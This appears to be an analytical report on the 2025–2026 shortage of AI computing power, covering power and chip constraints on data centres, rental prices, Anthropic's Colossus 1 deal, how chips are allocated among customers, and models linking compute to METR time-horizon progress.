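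BloombergNEF disagrees, and found in July that more than enough chip production was under way to meet demand. But it also expects energy to limit construction, so it may be comparing chip supply with demand from fewer sites. SemiAnalysis has changed its view of when chips become the main constraint. In March Chiam and colleagues wrote that chips had already replaced power, while in October Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote only that memory and logic chips might become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

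The case for chips becoming the lasting bottleneck is that builders are finishing sites faster than chip factories can expand. SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for 2027. New chips would need 38 to 68 gigawatts if sales grew 2.5-fold, so either sites or chips could run short first. If shortages of memory and logic chips hold growth to twofold, the need falls to about 30 to 54 gigawatts, and empty buildings become more likely than idle chips. Idle chips would be the more likely outcome if construction fell far short of the forecast or if chips used more power than expected.

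### Going off the grid

Newkirk and colleagues examined whether it is worth paying more for electricity to open a data centre sooner. They compared four ways to power a training site with 100,000 GPUs at 4,317 US locations. Two used solar panels and batteries, one used gas turbines with diesel backup, and one waited for a grid connection. The off-grid designs had to supply the site's full needs in at least 99 percent of hours. For each location, the researchers used a model of hourly weather, cooling and battery wear to search for the cheapest design that met this standard.

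The usual measure of energy cost divides a system's lifetime costs by the electricity it delivers, discounting both so that later years count for less. Newkirk and colleagues added the value of the computing lost during construction:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + running costs + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They valued lost computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour, a market rental price. They assumed that getting power takes two years from solar, about four from gas, and 2.5 to 5 years from the grid.

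Grid power is usually the cheapest option if delays don't matter. The study puts it at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston. In West Texas, solar with batteries costs 33 cents if the site uses alternating current and 27 cents if the whole site runs on direct current. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so running the whole site on it requires less conversion equipment and wastes less power. Solar costs also depend heavily on the longest cloudy spell. Solar power costs 21 cents at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one in northern California, though both get almost the same annual sunshine.

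Counting lost computing changes the result.

| Cheapest option after counting lost computing | Gas takes 4 years | Gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Gas turbines | almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 15% | 9% |

A rough calculation shows why. At $2.40 an hour per GPU, 100,000 GPUs are worth $2.1 billion a year. The site draws about 100 megawatts on average, so paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5.5 costs an extra $190 million a year, or about $2.2 billion over 25 years at the study's 7 percent discount rate. Opening one year sooner would roughly cover that extra cost, and opening two years sooner would more than cover it. This fits the study's finding that the grid remains the best choice in East Texas, where power is cheap and a connection takes three years.

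The result depends on assuming that the GPUs would otherwise sit idle. A developer that could delay buying them would lose only the rent minus the cost of the chips. In the break-even example, chips account for about 70 percent of yearly costs, which would leave a loss of roughly $0.70 an hour, well below the $1.61 at which solar and the grid cost the same at the median location. A delayed site also loses less if chips are the scarcest input, because its chips can be used elsewhere. However, Newkirk and colleagues consider $2.40 a minimum, because a frontier developer may earn much more from a chip than its rental price.

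Their estimates of grid waits are also uncertain because they come from power plants' applications to connect. Their grid prices leave out new lines and substations, which favours the grid, but they also assume that developers can get land without delay and that suppliers can deliver direct-current equipment that nobody has yet tested at this scale, which favours off-grid solar. Latitude Media reports that only one off-grid site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had been built by July 2026, and it uses gas turbines and batteries. The case that off-grid sites are faster to build is therefore stronger than the case for powering them with solar.

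### Cutting power at peak hours

Developers may also get a connection sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is short. Grids are built to meet peak demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, peak demand is about 86 gigawatts and average demand is 54, according to Bashir and colleagues. A site that can cut its use on the hottest afternoons may not need new power plants or lines, even if it uses as much power as any other site for most of the year.

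*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that existing US power systems could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their possible yearly consumption, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1 percent. Even the lower figure is about one and a half times the 50 gigawatts that US developers have scheduled for 2026 and 2027. Both figures are upper limits because the study did not model transmission bottlenecks, which could keep the spare power from reaching a particular site.

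Losing 0.25 percent of a year's output would cost a one-gigawatt data centre only about $30 million of the $12.1 billion it has to earn. Operators can pause training after saving its progress, move work to another region, or run on batteries. Serving users is harder to interrupt, especially if their demand peaks when air-conditioning use does. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that developers are increasingly turning to such flexibility.

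Utilities need to know that a site will cut its power use when asked, and by how much. Sudden, uncoordinated cuts are dangerous. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1.5 gigawatts to disconnect within seconds, a drop that the US grid reliability body compared to losing a large nuclear plant. Bashir and colleagues argue that data centres already have the batteries and scheduling software to adjust their demand, but that data centres and utilities lack the shared controls and incentives to coordinate these adjustments.

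### Does a bigger expansion take longer?

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing capacity would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Investors uncertain about returns would fund expansion in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and check the results before paying for the next. Each step would require a slower kind of construction than the one before.

| What a developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
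|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major chip-factory upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year with each of the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion. OpenAI's computing stock was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess was that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. This roughly five-year delay is longer than the lead time added by any single step because Epoch AI assumed that delays accumulate.

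Long lead times slow the growth of data-centre capacity only if delays keep lengthening or if investors wait for the results of one project before ordering the next. If capacity is due to double every year and every project opens six months late, capacity is always 29 percent below plan but still doubles every year. Epoch AI acknowledged that better forecasts of returns, or starting work on permits before funding arrives, could reduce how much lead times slow growth.

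Construction since then has not shown the predicted slowdown. When Epoch AI made the argument, the largest AI site it knew of drew about 300 megawatts. By November 2026, the largest had more than three times that in IT power alone. The Abilene campus was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began, and by November had roughly 1.0 to 1.15 gigawatts including overhead. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of chips sold worldwide was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Investors have not waited between steps either, since Anthropic had already committed nearly $900 billion.

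This is only a weak test of the argument. Growth of 2.5-fold is less than half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it should lengthen lead times by only about five months. That is too little to show up clearly in a year of sales. New chip factories, the slowest item in the table, are also only now becoming important. If memory and logic chips hold back growth in 2027 and 2028, Epoch AI will have been right about the mechanism but will have expected it to take effect too soon.

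### How many projects are late?

Sightline Climate (2026) predicted in March that 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Sightline tracks 777 large projects announced since 2024, totalling 190 gigawatts. Of the projects due in 2025, 26 percent were late. In Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed this year*, Sightline analyst Olivia Wang argues that delays will be worse for the 2026 projects because developers planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labour and equipment.

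Goldman Sachs reaches a similar view from different data. In the past, about 72 percent of US data centres due within four quarters opened on time. Goldman expects this to fall to about 60 percent for capacity due in the next year and 50 percent over two years. But its forecast of 95 gigawatts of US capacity by the end of 2027 does not seem to account for these delays. Goldman says 95 gigawatts is more than double the 2025 level, so capacity would have to rise by at least 47 gigawatts, and developers have scheduled only 50. If 50 to 60 percent of that opened on time, capacity would rise by 25 to 30 gigawatts.

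Knuhtsen and colleagues say claims of widespread delay are exaggerated. According to them, two hyperscalers alone have more capacity under construction than the 5 gigawatts Sightline counted, and most of the supposedly late projects were never likely to open in 2026. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas with 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project credible once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits.

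Data-centre projects can be delayed even at an advanced stage. Core Scientific planned to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave in Texas and elsewhere by mid-2025, but permits, bad weather and design changes for Nvidia's GB200 pushed the work back. Developers new to the business often leave too little time for such problems.

Both sides can be right because they count different projects. Delays are common among announced projects but much rarer among those that experienced companies are building. Sightline's percentage is therefore useful for judging announcements but a poor guide to total supply. About a quarter of the projects Sightline followed in 2025 were late, yet Goldman counted 8.5 gigawatts of new US capacity that year, up from 6.4 the year before.

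Cancellations also reduce total capacity less than they seem to. Most cancelled projects had ordered no equipment. When a developer gives up a transformer order, the manufacturer can offer the transformer to the next buyer in a queue three or four years long, so another site may open sooner.

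## What do AI companies do when computing power is short, and which of them gain?

New capacity takes years to build, so when demand for coding agents jumped in late 2025, AI companies had to compete for chips that were already running or about to be. Data-centre space was already scarce. CBRE, a property-services firm, put vacancy in the main North American markets at a record low of 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025. That figure covers all kinds of computing, and a fully let building can still contain idle chips, so the rental price of chips is better evidence of a shortage.

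SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026), which uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, although most observers had expected rents for these older chips to fall as Blackwells arrived.

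SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells price data and helps AI companies find chips. However, price rises by the big sellers support its account. Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia GPUs by 20 percent in mid-2026, according to the newsletter ARPU. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 percent in July. *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius increased its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October.

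Higher server prices contributed, along with demand. Memory prices soared in January, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of memory. Some cloud firms then delayed or abandoned orders, which kept chips off the rental market.

Some companies had spare chips during the same months, which can happen even when the market as a whole is short. Meta discussed leasing out part of its computing capacity, which the critic Ed Zitron took as a sign that it had built too much. Epoch AI calculated that the newest racks could serve the world's token traffic many times over, which also suggests spare capacity, though the calculation probably overstates what chips produce in practice. But chip rents kept rising until the autumn, and they would have fallen if there had been more spare chips than customers wanted to rent.

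### Limits, smaller models and dropped products

Most individual users pay a flat monthly fee, so for them the shortage meant tighter limits. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude began reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowance would run out faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions.

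Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, told the magazine that flat fees cause trouble because someone who uses AI ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. A heavy user of email, by contrast, costs the provider little more than a light one. AI developers could charge more, but Heim thinks they prefer usage limits because everyone can still use the product.

Developers can also use less computing power on each answer. Anthropic lowered a default setting for how its model thinks and made the smaller Claude Sonnet the default model. ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses a model based on how hard the question is. These measures save computing power on requests that don't need a large model, but users with hard questions may get worse answers without knowing why.

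OpenAI went further and began closing Sora, its video generator, while the weekly number of developers using its coding tool, Codex, grew to 4 million. Closing Sora freed chips for other work, though OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for dropping it.

The largest developers also looked for extra chips. They normally sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more, which hold roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. They covered the wait for these clusters to open by renting smaller amounts on shorter contracts and renewing their leases on old H100s and H200s. This left fewer chips in the part of the market where smaller companies usually rent.

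### Anthropic's use of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from its competitor SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk said that SpaceX could spare the site because it had already moved training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a different explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If so, the chips were available because SpaceX could not use them well, and their availability is weak evidence about demand.

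The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI counts the site as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the deal enlarged its fleet by up to 30 percent without any construction.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on its paid plans, stopped reducing limits at peak hours for individual subscribers, and let software developers send many more requests to its Opus models. The company relaxed the limits as soon as it had more chips, which is good evidence that a shortage had caused them.

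Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) calculates that Anthropic is paying about $5.27 per GPU-hour, more than twice the March price of an H100 on a one-year contract, although some of the chips are newer than the H100. SpaceX gained a large income from a site it was struggling to use. But after an initial period, SpaceX, which is also a competitor, could use the 90-day exit clause to take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity.

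### Had the shortage eased by late 2026?

GPU rents fell in November, especially for small clusters. In *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) reports that SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the going rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

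New US rules caused part of the fall. They stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, whose owners then needed other customers. The head of one cloud firm estimated that this might return about 1 gigawatt to the market, around 3 percent of the 30 gigawatts of AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That estimate comes from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Ornn, a company that tracks rental deals, told TechCrunch that the rules had caused a one-off dip.

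Prices were still well above their level at the end of the summer. The table shows how much they had changed. It includes two indexes for the B200 because their figures differ.

| Hourly rent | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| B200 (Ornn) | $6.38, early September 2026 | $8.92, early December 2026 | +40% |
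| B200 (SemiAnalysis) | $5.52, early September 2026 | $6.62, early December 2026 | +20% |

Ornn's B200 price had fallen about 9 percent from its peak in early November, reversing only part of the autumn's rise. The indexes differ because companies negotiate most rentals privately. In mid-October, for example, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

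Large clusters remained scarce. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's statement on 28 November that SpaceX's rental prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk was defending SpaceX's income, but his claim is plausible because scattered spare servers cannot replace a large cluster for training.

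Between late August and late November, rents for B200 chips rose 48 percent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. To earn the same margin on newly rented chips, Anthropic would have needed to sell about 2.9 times as many tokens per chip. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that are turning customers away do not usually cut prices, so the two developers were probably less short of inference capacity than in the spring. Better software may also have let them produce more tokens from the same chips.

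On this evidence, the shortage had eased for users and small renters by December, but not for companies that wanted large clusters. It may ease further, because JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX has reason to find tenants before those chips arrive, because most of its leases are short.

### Who gets the chips?

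Sellers can raise the price until demand matches supply, ration chips or usage among their customers, or honour long-term contracts first and sell whatever is left. Each method leaves different customers without access.

Suppose a region has 100 chips and three customers want 130 between them. A developer wants 80 and can earn $10 an hour from each chip, a software company wants 30 and can earn $6 an hour from each, and a university wants 20 and can pay $3 an hour for each. In the contracts column, the software company signed for all 30 of its chips two years ago and the developer then took the remaining 70.

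| Customer | Wants | By price | By equal quota | By long contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80 | 80 | 62 | 70 |
| Software company | 30 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| University | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

If chips are allocated by price, the rent settles at $6 and the university gets none. The chips go where they earn most, but earnings don't reliably reflect the value of research that anyone can use. A quota keeps everyone supplied, and the heaviest user loses most. Anthropic's limits in March followed this pattern, and a casual user would hardly have noticed them.

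Long contracts favour companies that could predict demand and afford to commit early, and newcomers lose most. A software company with such a contract keeps chips that a developer values more, unless it sublets them, as SemiAnalysis found some renters doing. Even hourly rentals favoured existing customers in early 2026, because those who already had chips refused to give them up. Providers change their hourly prices only occasionally, so when demand jumps, the chips sell out at the old price.

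The real market combines these methods, and customers who cannot make long-term commitments pay far more. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prices in cloud companies' disclosures.

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| 3 years | over $20 million |
| 5 years | $9.7 to $18.7 million |

Contract length explains only part of the difference. The companies signed these deals at different times and for different chips, and some count only IT power while others may not. Customers' credit matters too. IREN, a cloud company, borrowed at about 7 percent to build for Microsoft but at 9 percent to build for customers with weaker credit. Its recent contracts also require customers to pay 45 to 55 percent of the cost of the GPUs in advance, compared with about a third for Microsoft. If the GPUs cost $29 million per megawatt, as Microsoft's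 did, the advance payment is $13 to $16 million per megawatt.

### How much compute the largest developers have

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic's share is less certain. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic used at least a million H100-equivalents, partly from an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Adding OpenAI's 1.74 million gives about 17 percent of the 16 million that were probably operating worldwide.

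These figures leave out chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Including them could add about 5 percentage points.

Both companies have been growing faster than the industry. If a group of developers starts with share s, its share after t years is

share = s × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's example, developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share therefore rises by a third each year and doubles in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3)). The table adds two cases in which world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the rate since 2024.

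| Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Once the developers have 80 percent of the world's compute, taking the rest would increase theirs by only a quarter, and after that it can grow only as fast as the world's total.

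Making total computing power grow faster would be extremely expensive. Chips' performance per dollar improves by about 35 percent a year, so quadrupling computing power each year would require spending to almost triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the industry would have to spend about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is around 8 percent of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks such spending would be feasible only if AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth.

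Developers may also slow down well before they run out of chips to take over from other customers, because those customers hold much of the world's compute on long contracts. Developers would have to wait for the contracts to expire or pay the customers to give them up, as Anthropic in effect did with Colossus 1.

### Will two companies outbid everyone else?

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's compute by 2028 because they earn more from each chip than other customers. His top figure for Anthropic is $50 million a year per megawatt. A company earning that much can pay well above the usual rent and still profit, while a customer earning $12 million per megawatt has to drop out of the bidding. The winner can use the extra compute to train a better model, attract more customers and bid more next time.

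The margin is much smaller across a whole company. Anthropic's overall revenue is about $22 million per megawatt, which leaves roughly $15 million for compute after staff and other expenses. It could therefore afford most five-year contracts, but it would lose money at the short-term price of $40 million unless nearly all the extra chips served paying customers. Anthropic can outbid others for inference capacity more easily than for research capacity.

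Patel also estimates that the two companies are taking about a third of the compute coming online in 2026. If buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents that year, the two companies' stock would reach almost 14 million, or about 27 percent of the world's total. They would then have to take about 54 percent of the compute added in 2027 and 2028 to hold half of the total by the end of 2028, if the total grows 2.6-fold a year. That is possible, but it would be a big increase from their estimated one-third share of new compute in 2026.

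Google is the clearest exception to Patel's argument. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and designs its own chips, so it does not have to outbid other companies to supply Google DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's operating total, or nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI had. Just over half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which supplies some of it to Anthropic. Google could keep more for itself as contracts expire. Even so, it ran short and agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX at about $11.46 an hour, more than twice Anthropic's rate.

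Open-weight models threaten the high earnings that Patel's argument depends on. Any cloud company can run them, so a customer who switches moves money from OpenAI or Anthropic to another bidder for the same chips. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses can now get a lot of work done with fairly cheap models and that the heaviest users of AI are slowing their spending the most. Ramp has data only on its own customers' spending, but a slowdown among the heaviest users would hurt the leading developers most.

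New cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN spread the ownership of chips more widely than they spread access to them. They need loans to buy chips, and lenders prefer a five-year contract with a large customer. Much of what the cloud companies build therefore goes to the same few customers. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease, which makes the loan cheaper, and lets an AI developer use the chips.

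OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore probably keep gaining share for the next year or two, but a majority by 2028 depends on their earning much more per chip than Google and the companies that run open-weight models. Owners with spare chips have profited most from the shortage. SemiAnalysis expects the biggest gains to go to cloud companies with many H100s, contracts that expire soon or new capacity about to open, because they can charge higher rents while their costs stay the same.

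### Start-ups and universities

Renting 64 H100s for a year would have cost a start-up about $950,000 at October 2025 prices and $1.3 million at March 2026 prices, if it could find them. Some of the larger new cloud firms had stopped renting out single servers. Smaller AI developers responded by signing contracts of more than four years and paying over 20 percent in advance, terms that suit a company with fresh investment much better than one that relies on its revenue.

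Small renters also paid more for the same chips. Before SpaceX's November price cut, its small customers paid $15 to $15.50 an hour for Blackwells, about a third more than Google's rate. The cut removed most of that difference.

Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups then had the opposite problem, having committed to more servers than they needed, and were quietly looking for tenants (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). This helps other small companies, which can now rent from them, but a start-up that signed when prices peaked may have to sublet at a loss.

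Universities were short of chips well before 2026. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five. They also tested how far careful engineering could help. Pythia-1B's developers originally trained the small language model on 64 GPUs in 3 days, and the study showed that 4 GPUs could do it in 18 days. That takes about a third of the GPU time, but a researcher waits six times as long for each result.

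The survey came before the price rise, so it cannot show how much worse access became. The rise hurts researchers who rent chips, because grants are usually fixed in dollars. A grant of $100,000 bought about 59,000 hours on an H100 in October 2025 and 43,000 in March 2026, or 28 percent fewer. Universities that own their chips avoid the higher rents until they need to replace those chips or add more. Barnett found that many useful methods can be invented with only a few GPUs. The shortage therefore probably limits academics' ability to test ideas at full scale, or to check developers' claims about large models, more than their ability to come up with ideas.

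## How much would a shortfall slow AI progress?

Academics lack the compute to test ideas at full scale, and frontier developers could face the same shortage. How much this would slow them depends on whether they lose part of their compute once or their compute grows more slowly for years.

Suppose a developer's compute triples every year, and late sites leave it with 30 percent less than it planned. Growing back to the planned level takes ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln 3 years, or about four months. If growth then continues at the old rate, the developer reaches every later level of compute four months late. If compute triples only every two years, the delay gets longer with each level.

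| Compute needed, relative to today | Years at full growth | Years after losing 30% | Years at half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 6.6 | 12.6 |

If data centres all opened a few months late, the loss would be one-off, but growth itself would slow if memory chips remained scarce or lenders refused to fund ever-larger projects. The one-off loss would at first leave a developer's models slightly less than four months behind, because the developer would keep all the training methods it had already found.

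### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned this kind of reasoning into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. Human time serves as a measure of a task's difficulty, so the time horizon is not how long the agent works.

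From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute also grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. The model explains the first trend by the second, starting from this equation:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. F is the unknown relationship between this "effective" compute and the horizon. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

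growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here E is experimental compute, and k, λ and β are constants. Dividing by A^β represents improvements getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so A's growth rate must be λ/β times E's. At recent growth rates, A's growth gets close to this steady rate within months.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experimental compute grow in step. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, each doubling of effective compute must have multiplied the horizon by the same factor. The two equations then reduce to one:

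growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1 percent more training compute. The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times the compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold through larger training runs and 2.7-fold through better algorithms, or 7.7-fold altogether. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen.

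To check whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

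The gains shrank for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text instead of giving the larger models more. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are not much evidence. The test also leaves out the second equation, in which better algorithms depend on more compute.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth in compute will slow from about 2028. In that forecast, AI does not reach 50 percent reliability on tasks that take people a month until 2033, whereas the earlier trend implies 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because AI starts out able to do only shorter tasks at 80 percent reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

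The paper presents this scenario mainly as an illustration, and its results depend heavily on γ. A version with diminishing returns to compute fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

### Faster progress without a matching rise in compute

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025. If this pace continued, the horizon would pass a working month of 167 hours around September 2027, well before the date in either of the 2025 forecasts.

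The model can explain this only if the growth rate of R&D compute rose by a factor of about 1.9, as the horizon's growth rate did. A developer whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have needed it to grow about 15-fold a year. Nothing suggests that this happened. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. Its spending has since grown about threefold a year, enough to buy roughly four times as much compute each year if chips' performance per dollar keeps improving at its usual rate.

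The strict model, in which compute is the only input that matters, therefore fails for 2026. Compute may still matter a great deal, because something else could have raised the rate of progress, and a shortfall would then slow progress from that higher rate.

Part of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. METR (2026) found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks when it revised them in January, and it had timed people on only 5of the 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

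A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts doubt on a constant γ. But the flat stretch can't explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had passed 30 minutes, into the harder range, by early 2025.

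Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The extrapolations are Naam's, not METR's own measurements of those models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

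If the acceleration is real, reinforcement learning is one likely cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and those three focus mostly on programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning suits these subjects because software can check the answers. The fourth measure, which tests models without outside tools, showed no clear change, though there was little earlier data to compare it with. A new training method can raise A much faster than the second equation allows, but the faster growth may not last once developers have made the easy gains.

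Developers may also have used their existing compute differently. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, and gw attributes this partly to larger training runs on chips the company already had. Whitfill and colleagues' proportionality no longer holds if training compute grows faster than experimental compute. If total R&D compute grows fourfold in a year while the share used for training doubles from 10 to 20 percent, their equations give a horizon growth rate about a fifth higher than if the share had stayed the same. That accounts for only a small part of a near-doubling.

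### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

The remaining explanation is that AI now does much of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study in which a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Its estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the data include other developers' models.

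METR saw no bottleneck ahead for Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the best evidence on whether a chip shortage would slow Anthropic down.

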